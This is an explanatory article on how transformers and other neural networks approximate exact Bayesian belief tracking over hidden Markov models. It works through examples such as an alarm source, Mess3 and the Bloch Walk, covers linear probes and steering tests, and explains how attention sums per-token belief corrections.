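# How neural networks approximate Bayesian belief tracking when exact updating is infeasible

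## What is belief tracking, and when can it not be done exactly?

Belief tracking means keeping a running estimate of something hidden and revising it as evidence comes in. The tracking is exact when the estimate is a probability distribution and every revision follows Bayes' rule. If the tracker also has the right model of how the evidence is generated, no other method predicts better on average. Neural networks that predict sequences, including the transformers behind current language models, face this problem at every step of their input, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into them. For many sources, the exact calculation is more than a finite network can do, so the network can only approximate it. Which approximation it learns in training determines where its predictions go wrong.

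### Next-token prediction and its score

The networks discussed here are trained to predict the next token in a sequence. Tokens are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, such as word fragments or the digits 0 and 1. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training reduces the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a token assigned a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a token assigned 1/8 gives a loss of three bits.

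Some loss is unavoidable, because most sources are partly random. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token and $q$ is the network's forecast, the expected loss above that floor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero only when $q$ equals $p$.

### Hidden Markov models and the belief state

The past matters for prediction because sources have memory, which their tokens seldom show directly. The standard model of such a source is the hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) represents a hidden Markov model with one matrix per token. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits the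 token $x$ and moves to state $j$.

A predictor that knows all these matrices still does not know which state the source is in. The most it can have is a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the tokens so far. Write it as a row vector $\eta$. When the token $x$ arrives, the exact update is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum of the entries above it. The multiplication favours the states that explain the token well and also moves probability along the source's transitions. The denominator is the probability that the old belief gave to this token, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. Nothing else about the past is worth keeping, since the probability of any continuation, however long, follows from $\eta$ by further multiplication.

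### An alarm with two regimes

Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A machine has a low-alarm regime and a high-alarm regime. At each step an alarm sounds with probability 0.1 in the low regime and 0.9 in the high one, and the regime then persists with probability 0.8. With the low regime listed first, the two matrices are

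$$T^{(\text{alarm})}=\begin{pmatrix}0.08&0.02\\0.18&0.72\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(\text{quiet})}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.18\\0.02&0.08\end{pmatrix}.$$

The belief starts at even odds, $(0.5,\,0.5)$. An alarm gives $(0.13,\,0.37)$, which sums to 0.5, so the belief that the high regime governs the next step becomes 0.37/0.5 = 0.74. The alarm alone would have justified 0.9, but the regime may have switched since, which lowers the belief. A second alarm raises it to about 0.777, and even an endless run of alarms would raise it no higher than about 0.782.

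The predicted probability that the next token is an alarm is 0.1 plus 0.8 times this belief, which gives 0.692 after one alarm. A predictor that always predicted 0.5 would have a loss 0.109 bits higher on that token, on average.

| Last two tokens, after a start at 0.5 | Belief in the high-alarm regime | Probability of an alarm next |
|---|---|---|
| quiet, quiet | 0.223 | 0.278 |
| alarm, quiet | 0.344 | 0.375 |
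| quiet, alarm | 0.656 | 0.625 |
| alarm, alarm | 0.777 | 0.722 |

The source has two states, but two tokens already lead to four different beliefs. From any belief the tracker can reach, an alarm leads to a value between 0.615 and 0.784, and a quiet step leads to a value between 0.216 and 0.385. These ranges do not overlap, and neither update maps two different beliefs to the same value. Two different histories of equal length therefore end in different beliefs, so the number of beliefs doubles with each token. After 16 tokens, Feng and Meng count 65,536.

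### Which histories can share a state

A predictor with limited memory can save memory by merging some of these histories. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out when this can be done without making predictions worse. They put two histories in the same group, called a causal state, exactly when both give the same probability to every possible future of every length. They proved that no other grouping of histories leaves less uncertainty about the future, and that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the complete history. This is because a forecast depends on the past only through the probabilities that the past gives to futures, and all histories in a group share those probabilities.

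If two histories belong to the same causal state, adding the same token to both produces longer histories that also share a causal state. Otherwise, some continuation would have had different probabilities after the two original histories, which contradicts the definition. A running tracker needs this property so that it never has to separate histories it has already merged. Paul Riechers, who co-founded the research organisation Simplex, summarised the rule for grouping histories in an interview with Filan, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*: "don't distinguish pasts that don't distinguish themselves for the purpose of prediction."

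Two histories can be treated as equivalent only if they give the same forecasts for futures of every length, not just for the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues discuss a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who comes in partway and sees 0 then 1 knows that a random digit is due. An observer who sees 1 then 0 cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next token. For the token after that, the first observer can be sure of a 0, while the second should expect a 1 with probability 3/4. A network that merged the two histories because their next-token forecasts agree would get that later forecast wrong for at least one of them.

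Grouping beliefs does not help in the alarm example, because each belief gives a different probability of an alarm at the next step. No two beliefs can share a causal state, so the source needs infinitely many groups even though it has only two hidden states. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) reports that this is the generic case. The mathematician David Blackwell had already recognized the underlying difficulty in the 1950s. It arises when the current hidden state and the emitted token together do not determine the next state. The source's next step depends only on its current state, but an observer has to infer that state, and the inference can depend on the whole past. *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning* (Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield, 2023) gives a milder example, a two-state source of 0s and 1s. The best predictor for this source must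 keep count of the 0s since the last 1, and that count has no upper limit.

Infinitely many beliefs can still fall into finitely many groups. Jurgens and Crutchfield construct a two-state source whose beliefs form a Cantor set, which is infinite, but whose output is a sequence of fair coin flips. All those beliefs lead to the same forecast, so one causal state is enough. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe such cases as rare and easy to check for.

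### What the two kinds of network keep

A recurrent network carries a fixed-size state from token to token. It computes $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,x_t)$ with the same function $f$ at every step. This has the same form as the exact update, which computes a new summary from the old one and a new token. But once the state drops information, the network cannot recover it later in the sequence.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes the standard transformer architecture. Each position in the sequence has a residual stream, a vector that starts as an encoding of the token and its position and to which every layer adds an update. Within a layer, attention lets each position read from itself and earlier positions. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position it can read from, then averages those positions' "value" vectors, giving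 the most weight to the best matches. The feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately.

The whole past thus stays available, and Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) observe in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a transformer can often wait to select relevant material until a prediction requires it. But an ordinary transformer has no state that it carries forward and revises. Activity flows from lower layers to higher ones, so each summary that depends on the previous one must sit in a higher layer, and the number of layers limits how many times the summary can be updated.

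Whether exact tracking is feasible depends on both the network and the source. Five different obstacles can make it infeasible, and a source can present one without the others.

### Too many beliefs for finite precision

The belief in the alarm example is a single number, which an activation with unlimited precision could hold exactly, but real activations have limited precision. To measure the consequence, Jurgens and Crutchfield divide the space of beliefs into cells of side $\epsilon$ and count the cells that contain at least one reachable belief. The count grows as $\epsilon^{-d}$, where $d$ is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs. For a set of dimension 1.5, each extra decimal place multiplies the count by about 32. A finite machine has to stop at some cell size and treat all beliefs inside a cell as the same.

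This obstacle can be mild. In the alarm example, each update shrinks the distance between any two beliefs by at least a fifth, so old rounding errors fade, and Feng and Meng prove that modest memory is enough to answer questions about the future to a set accuracy.

### Too many dimensions

Hidden states often consist of parts, such as the objects in a scene or the speakers in a conversation. A joint belief needs a probability for every combination of the parts' states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a factored representation, which holds a separate belief about each part. For $N$ parts with three states each, the joint belief takes $3^N-1$ dimensions and the factored one takes $2N$. With five parts, the joint belief takes 242 dimensions and the factored one takes 10. With twenty, they take about 3.5 billion and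 40. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) gives the general count for parts of unequal size. If part $n$ has $d_n$ states, the joint belief takes $\prod_n d_n - 1$ dimensions and the factored one takes $\sum_n (d_n - 1)$.

Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information only if the parts evolve independently of one another given the observed token. Otherwise evidence about one part is also evidence about another, and separate beliefs cannot represent that connection. The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. A residual stream of 120 numbers, the width of one network that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained, cannot give 242 independent quantities a direction each, however precisely it stores each number. People face the same combinatorial explosion, and Mozer and colleagues list some of the ways they cope, such as drawing a few samples or adopting the single most plausible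 account.

### More steps in a row than the network has layers

Exact updating computes each belief from the one before, but a transformer applies the same number of layers however long the input is. The clearest hard case involves no uncertainty. Five items sit in a row, and each token names a way to rearrange them. The hidden state is their current order, one of 120 possibilities. After every token, the correct belief puts all its weight on a single order, yet finding that order still requires composing every rearrangement so far.

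*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarises the formal limits on transformers. With fixed depth and limited numerical precision, they can solve only problems in TC⁰, roughly those that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve. Tracking the order of five items as they are rearranged is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally conjecture, no fixed transformer can track the order over inputs of unlimited length. A truly recurrent network avoids this limit because its computation gets deeper with every token, as *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) notes. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba also pass a state along, but the same analyses place them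 in TC⁰.

The limit is much less strict for inputs of bounded length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a network can recognize any regular language, meaning one that a machine with finitely many states can decide, if its number of layers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. With their construction, 32 layers cover strings of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers cover about 440,000. Mozer and colleagues object that such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's training runs partly address this objection, since the depth networks needed on hard regular languages grew roughly as the theory predicts.

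How far the depth results apply to probabilistic sources depends on the source. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) uses them to conclude that plain transformers are inadequate for hidden Markov models in general, which is a claim about the worst case. In the experiments of *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024), a constant depth was enough for hidden Markov models with random parameters, whatever the sequence length. Only specially structured models needed depth that grew with sequence length, again about logarithmically. When old evidence soon stops mattering, as with the alarm, a network has little need to compose a long chain.

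### No finite hidden Markov model

Some sources have no finite set of hidden states to track beliefs over. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) studies two of them. Repeated measurement of a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate the "Bloch Walk" process, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. Neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum memory can generate the "Moon" process. Every process has a hidden Markov model if infinitely many states are allowed, but a machine cannot store a separate probability for each of infinitely many states.

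Both processes still have a compact description in a generalised hidden Markov model, where the vector $\eta$ need not be a list of probabilities and the matrices may contain negative entries. The update formula is unchanged, and for the Bloch Walk the vector has three components. A network's activations are real numbers, so they can represent such a vector, and Riechers and colleagues find that the activations of trained networks do correspond to it.

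### Too many possibilities to sum over

All of this has assumed a predictor that knows the source's matrices. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, drop the assumption. In their experiments every sequence comes from a source with fresh parameters $\theta$, so training can teach a network only what the sequences share: the family of sources and the prior $\pi$ over its members. The Bayes predictor, which knows both, averages over all members of the family,

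$$Q(x_{1:n})=\int P_\theta(x_{1:n})\,\pi(d\theta),\qquad Q(b\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{Q(x_{1:t}\,b)}{Q(x_{1:t})}.$$

This is still belief tracking. The parameters have become a part of the hidden state that never changes within a sequence.

Sometimes the average is easy to compute. For a coin whose bias towards heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability, each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so a predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails. Another of Feder and Urbanke's sources is much harder. Each token stands for a pair of coordinates, one with two possible values and one with eight, and each coordinate follows its own random chain. Every sequence has its own hidden table that assigns the 16 pairs to 16 labels, and the exact predictor has to weigh all of the roughly 21 trillion possible tables. Many of them differ only in how a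 coordinate's values are named, but treating those as the same still leaves about 260 million.

At this size, Feder and Urbanke can still evaluate the Bayes predictor numerically and compare networks against it. They report a network's gap to Bayes, which is its expected log loss minus that of the Bayes predictor on the same sequences. When the test sequences come from the training family, this gap is an average KL divergence between the two forecasts, so it cannot be negative. With 64 labels instead of 16, there are around $10^{89}$ tables. The researcher cannot sum over that many one by one either, and unless the sum has a shortcut, nobody can say how far the network is from the best possible prediction.

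## Can a network find a compact exact form after all?

Some sums over vast numbers of possibilities can be computed without adding every term, and a source that needs infinitely many hidden states may still be described with three numbers. Trained networks learn some of these compact forms. The cases where they come closest to exact belief tracking provide a baseline for judging their approximations elsewhere.

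### The Mess3 fractal

Early evidence came from a small source called Mess3, on which Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer in 2024. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. The state it arrives in then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The matrix for A is the product of these two sets of probabilities,

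$$T^{(A)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.9&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0&0\\0&0.075&0\\0&0&0.075\end{pmatrix},$$

and the matrices for B and C follow by relabelling the states.

Starting from equal probabilities for the three states, observing A gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B follows, the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Observing B and then A gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052) instead. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. After many updates, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

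The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of 10 tokens. It received only the tokens, never the hidden states or the beliefs. After training, the researchers computed the exact belief $b$ for each input and fitted a linear map from the network's activations $a$,

$$b\approx Wa+c,$$

choosing $W$ and $c$ to minimise the squared error. Such a map is called a linear probe. It picked out a plane in the residual stream on which the activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fit held up when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

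In Mess3, a linear map recovers the belief exactly from the next-token probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear probe therefore cannot show whether a network represents beliefs or only next-token forecasts.

In other sources, different beliefs can give the same next-token forecast. This is true of many of the 36 possible beliefs for a source that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. In the transformer that Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained on this source, distances between the represented beliefs matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95 ($R^2$ is the share of variation that a fit explains, so 1 is perfect). For distances between next-token forecasts, the $R^2$ was only 0.31. No single layer represented the whole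 geometry, so the probe had to read all the layers together.

Ray, Riechers and Shai used a mixture of two Mess3 sources, with each sequence generated entirely by one of them. Beliefs about this mixture have five dimensions, while next-token forecasts have two. A probe recovered the beliefs on held-out contexts with an $R^2$ of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The belief geometry emerged most cleanly in networks initialized with small weights.

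### Beliefs that are not probabilities

Two numbers are enough to write down a Mess3 belief. The Bloch Walk and Moon sources are harder, because their only finite description is a generalised hidden Markov model. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (2025) defines such a model by a starting vector $\eta_0$ and one real matrix per token, with sequence probabilities

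$$\Pr(x_1\dots x_n)=\eta_0\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}\,\mathbf{1}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a fixed column vector, not necessarily made of ones. It satisfies $\eta_0\mathbf{1}=1$, and the sum of the token matrices leaves it unchanged. Entries can be negative only if no sequence gets a negative probability.

For the Bloch Walk, which has the tokens 0 to 3, the vector is $(1,u,v)$ and starts at $(1,0,0)$. With the parameters that Riechers and colleagues used, token 0 has probability $0.25+0.0687v$, and its arrival changes the coordinates to

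$$u'=\frac{-0.240\,u}{0.25+0.0687\,v},\qquad v'=\frac{0.0687+0.25\,v}{0.25+0.0687\,v}.$$

The update for token 1 reverses the sign of 0.0687, and the updates for tokens 2 and 3 are the same as those for 0 and 1 with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. If the first token is 0, $v$ moves from 0 to 0.275. If the next token is 2, $u$ becomes 0.275 and $v$ becomes −0.264. These two coordinates determine the probability of every continuation, of any length.

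Simplex explains the difference geometrically. An ordinary model's hidden states are mutually exclusive, so there are finitely many states of certainty, and every belief is a mixture of them. In the Bloch Walk, beliefs lie in a disc, and each point on its edge is a separate state of certainty. The Moon source also has a three-component vector, but its beliefs lie on curves that no finite quantum model produces.

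Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what their state keeps, on sequences of eight tokens. They compared the exact beliefs with those of an order-3 Markov approximation, which uses only the last three tokens. For the Bloch Walk, this approximation has 64 states, the same as the number of units in each layer, so it would have fit in the networks. They measured the angle between every pair of beliefs by cosine similarity and checked whether the beliefs read out by a probe preserved these angles.

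| Source | Smallest exact model | $R^2$ with exact beliefs | $R^2$ with order-3 approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | three hidden states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | one qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | three-component vector, neither classical nor quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Networks with random weights fitted the exact beliefs poorly. On the Bloch Walk, training cut the readout error for the exact beliefs by more than 80%, while the fit to the order-3 approximation stayed poor throughout.

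The comparison rules out only one approximation, and a less crude one might have done better. The sequences were also short. With four kinds of token and up to eight tokens per context, there are only 87,380 different contexts, and a classical model with enough states could reproduce all of their probabilities. The training data therefore didn't require a nonclassical model, yet the networks learned the two-coordinate form.

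### What "quantum" means here

The networks ran on ordinary hardware and read ordinary tokens. "Quantum" describes the mathematics of the smallest model of the data, in which $u$ and $v$ are coordinates that physicists use for the state of a qubit. The result does not make neural networks a substitute for quantum computers, because a generalised hidden Markov model may need up to $4^N$ dimensions to imitate $N$ qubits. Riechers and colleagues estimate that copying the 4,000 error-corrected qubits needed to break common encryption would take at least $2^{4001}-2$ neurons, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

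The networks only approximate the compact form, because they store each activation as a 32-bit number with about seven significant digits. A machine with finite precision has finitely many states, and no such machine generates the Bloch Walk exactly. Riechers and colleagues therefore claim agreement only up to machine precision. The compact form removes the need for an infinite list of probabilities, but rounding error and any error left after training remain.

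### How close the predictions come

Geometric fit does not measure prediction accuracy. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares networks with the exact answer on tasks where memorising is infeasible.

In the pairing task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. About $2.4\times10^{18}$ pairings are possible, but the exact predictor only has to track which outputs have been used, because it gives equal probability to each of the rest. Before the $k$-th pair, $21-k$ outputs remain, so the entropy, or uncertainty, of its prediction is $\log_2(21-k)$ bits.

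In the filtering task, every sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A header encodes the model's matrices. The network has to read them and apply the exact update to the observations that follow. In a recall task, the network has to produce the partner of a cue that appeared earlier, which tests lookup more than belief tracking.

For pairing and filtering, Agarwal and colleagues report the average absolute difference in entropy between the network's forecast and the exact predictor's.

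| Architecture | Pairing, error in bits | Filtering, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network given the whole context | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

A transformer tuned for filtering had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer in the table, with almost the same number of parameters. Mamba's lead over the transformer in the table may therefore be due more to tuning than to architecture. On another task, linear regression with a known prior, a transformer came within a KL divergence of 0.034 nats of the exact forecast (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.22 nats for a feedforward network.

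Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot carry a belief through changing hidden states. That seems too broad, because the LSTMs of Riechers and colleagues represented beliefs about Mess3 and the Bloch Walk well. Each of those networks learned a single source, so its weights could encode that source's matrices. In the filtering task, the matrices change with every sequence, so the network has to multiply its belief by numbers it has just read. The LSTM may have failed because of this added demand or, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, because of the training procedure.

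Entropy is also an incomplete measure. Forecasts of 70% and 30% for the same event have equal entropy, though at most one of them is right. For filtering, Agarwal and colleagues also report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. These two figures are inconsistent, since a distance of that size implies a divergence of at least 0.00065 nats. Both are small, but the entropy errors are safer to rely on.

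Agarwal and colleagues claim exact inference only for posteriors that factorise step by step over the input, as in filtering and elimination. They exclude general inference about which model produced the data. The filtering task doesn't require that inference because the header gives the matrices, whereas Feder and Urbanke's networks had to infer their source's parameters from the sequence.

Whether exact tracking is infeasible therefore depends partly on how a network represents the belief. The belief in the Bloch Walk takes infinitely many probabilities in one form but only two coordinates in another, and the pairing task takes either $2.4\times10^{18}$ hypotheses or 20 marks. The factored representations that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues study also make the belief more compact. A better form does not remove every obstacle. The order of five items is already compact, but tracking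 it is difficult because of the number of steps that must be done in sequence. For natural language, Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect the full belief to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold it only in compressed form.

### Does a readable belief mean an exact update?

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the belief, but not that the network uses this information or computed it by Bayes' rule. Shai, Marzen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for Bayesian updating. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so exact prediction does not require a belief that a linear probe can read.

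In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the original Mess3 network's activations along the directions a probe had found. If the network uses those directions, its next-token forecast should move to the one the new belief implies. With the ordinary least-squares probe, the kind used in 2024, the forecast barely moved.

The reason lies in how least squares weights directions. Take a direction in which the activations have variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the belief. The probe gives it the weight

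$$w=\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ took 91.5% of the squared weight.

Choosing the probe's penalty for its effect on steering raised the readout error about 42-fold, from 0.000095 to 0.0040, but cut the steering error about 110-fold, from 0.214 to 0.00195. This probe's picture of the belief triangle was visibly distorted, as was the one from a method trained directly on the outcomes of interventions. The near-perfect fractal therefore makes the network's representation of the beliefs it uses look more precise than it is. Riechers and colleagues discarded very weak directions from their probes, but they chose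 the cutoff for readout accuracy and did not test it by intervention.

The steering result doesn't test the update, because Emneby and colleagues intervened after the last layer, at the last token, where a change can affect only the current forecast. Testing the update would mean changing a belief at one position and checking whether later beliefs follow from it by Bayes' rule. Balcells and colleagues came closer, using open language models that read sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. When they shifted the represented belief, the forecasts moved towards those the new belief implied. It remains unresolved whether the part of the belief not needed to predict the next token affects later predictions. Their results also show that accurate readout of beliefs doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Probes recovered the beliefs with peak $R^2$ values of 0.83 to 0.99, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B,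 typically forecast only as accurately as a predictor limited to the last three to five tokens.

Testing a network on longer inputs than it was trained on is a more direct check of whether it learned an exact update, because an exact update works equally well at every position. Agarwal and colleagues trained their tuned transformer on 20 observations per sequence. Its average error rose from 0.000075 bits with 20 observations to 0.0125 bits with 30 and 0.029 bits with 50. They take the smooth rise, with no jump at position 20, as evidence of a general recursive algorithm. But one would also expect a nearly 400-fold increase from an approximation fitted to 20 steps. Simplex's work on Mess3 also suggests an approximation, since the activations between the first attention step and the feedforward network form a geometry that often differs from the exact one.

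## How does attention approximate a step-by-step update?

Exact updating has to go in order, because the right response to a token depends on the current belief. In the alarm example, the first alarm moved the belief much further than the second. Written out in full, the belief after the tokens $z_1,\dots,z_t$ is a product of matrices, rescaled to sum to one:

$$\eta_t=\frac{\pi\,T^{(z_1)}T^{(z_2)}\cdots T^{(z_t)}}{\pi\,T^{(z_1)}T^{(z_2)}\cdots T^{(z_t)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

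Here $\pi$ is the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the source spends in each hidden state. It is also the belief before any token arrives.

An attention layer handles all positions at once. While it computes the new vector for position ten, the new vector for position nine does not exist yet, so it has to work from the layer's inputs. At position $t$, an attention head (one query, key and value mechanism, of which a layer may have several) adds

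$$\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,v_s,$$

where $v_s$ is the value vector at position $s$ and $A_{t,s}$ is the attention that position $t$ pays to it. The attention weights cannot be negative, and they add up to one. The exact belief is a product in which every factor acts on the result of the earlier ones, whereas attention can only form a weighted sum.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a network handles this mismatch. They trained single-layer transformers on Mess3, the three-state source, and varied both of its parameters, the probability $x$ of moving to each of the other two states and the probability $\alpha$ that a state emits its own letter. They then recorded the activations for every possible input of up to ten tokens.

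### One correction per token

Their proposal is that attention treats each past token as if it were the only one. The calculation starts from $\pi$. For each token, it takes the shift in belief about the present state that this token would justify if all the others were unknown, and it adds up the shifts:

$$r_t=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\bigl[\Pr(S_t\mid z_s)-\pi\bigr],$$

where $S_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$. Each term depends on one token and on how long ago it came. Attention can supply exactly that, with the value vector giving the direction of the shift and the attention weight its strength.

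Older tokens count for less because the source may have changed state since. Each step that has passed multiplies the shift by the transition matrix $T$, the sum of the token matrices. In Mess3, this has a simple effect. Any departure from $\pi$ keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor $\lambda=1-3x$, which is an eigenvalue of $T$ (a number by which a matrix scales certain vectors without turning them). Hence

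$$\Pr(S_t\mid z_s)-\pi=\lambda^{\,t-s}\bigl[\Pr(S_s\mid z_s)-\pi\bigr].$$

With $x=0.15$, the eigenvalue is 0.55, and a token five steps back has about 5% of the weight of the newest one.

### A run of identical tokens

Suppose $x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.6$, and the input is a run of As. Before any token, each state has probability 1/3. The first A raises the probability of the state that favours A to 0.6, a shift of 0.267. The second A adds another 0.267, but by then the first shift has shrunk to 0.147, so the sum is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747.

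The exact update first accounts for a possible change of state, which lowers the belief from 0.6 to 0.48. It then applies Bayes' rule to the second A, which gives 0.288/0.392 = 0.735.

| As in a row | Exact belief in the favoured state | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| no limit | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overshoots because it adds 0.267 for every A. Under the exact update, each further A moves the belief less as the belief rises, because that A was already more likely. The change is 0.267 at first, then 0.255 and 0.234, and 0.218 at the end of a very long run.

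These figures are calculated from the equation. They do not measure a network, because activations fix the geometry only up to a linear map, so a network could store the same arrangement of points stretched, tilted or shifted. If a network did use 0.926 as its belief, it would be overconfident, but the effect on its forecast would be modest, since it would give another A a probability of 0.464 instead of the exact 0.440.

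### Checking the attention pattern

Piotrowski and colleagues could check three consequences of the proposal in the trained weights. Attention on a token should fall by the factor $\lambda$ with every further step, whatever the letters are. All value vectors for the same letter should be parallel. Where a token receives more attention, its value vector should be shorter, since only the product of attention and value vector matters.

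At $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, all of this held closely. Attention decayed roughly as $0.55^n$ with distance $n$ and hardly depended on the input letters. The value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, one per letter. Position 2 attended much more strongly to position 1 than later positions did to their immediate predecessors, presumably because it has only one predecessor. The value vector at position 1 was correspondingly shorter.

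The theory also predicts each position's embedding, the vector it starts with, because that vector and the position's attention to itself must add up to the newest token's correction. The prediction held from the third position on but failed at the first two, where the embeddings lay along the predicted line in the opposite direction. Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

The overall geometry matched best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range the mismatch grew gradually, although the overall structure stayed similar. Exactly how the mismatch depends on $\alpha$ remains open, but the formula suggests why it grows. At $\alpha=1/3$, every state emits all three letters equally often, so tokens carry no information. Near that value each token is only weak evidence, and a sum of separate corrections is nearly exact. With stronger evidence, the sum may no longer be a valid set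 of probabilities. For $x=0.15$, it stays between 0 and 1 on every input only if $\alpha$ lies between about 0.18 and 0.63. With the parameters of the original Mess3 experiment, $x=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.85$, two As in a row bring the sum to 1.29, while the exact belief is 0.975. An activation vector can lie outside the triangle of beliefs, but something later in the network then has to map it back.

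### The feedforward network bends the sum

In a one-layer transformer, only the feedforward network can bring attention's output closer to the exact beliefs. After attention, the activations in Piotrowski and colleagues' networks formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections and looked clearly different from the exact belief geometry. After the feedforward network, they closely resembled the exact geometry. The feedforward network stretches some regions of the space and compresses others, while keeping distinct regions apart. For the run of As, it would have to change 0.747 to 0.735 and 0.827 to 0.788. Piotrowski and colleagues give a formula for the attention stage but not for the feedforward transformation.

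There is a limit to what such a correction can do. The feedforward network works on one position's vector at a time, so it can give two histories different beliefs only if attention has left them at different points. The inputs AAAB and BBBA are a hard case. With the same parameters as before, the two calculations give these probabilities for the states that favour A, B and C:

| Input | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
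|---|---|---|
| AAAB | 0.412, 0.441, 0.147 | 0.472, 0.464, 0.064 |
| BBBA | 0.441, 0.412, 0.147 | 0.464, 0.472, 0.064 |

Under the exact update, the newest letter should slightly outweigh what came before it. In the sum it is slightly outweighed instead, and the two histories land at almost the same point. To correct this, a smooth bend of the plane would have to swap two neighbouring points. A network that failed to do so would make only slightly worse predictions, because the exact beliefs are also close together. The real activations also vary outside this plane. After attention, their two largest directions of variation accounted for 89% of the variance at these settings, and a third brought the total to almost 99%, so the feedforward network may have had other information to separate such cases. In networks with more layers, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the later layers refine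 the first layer's constrained beliefs.

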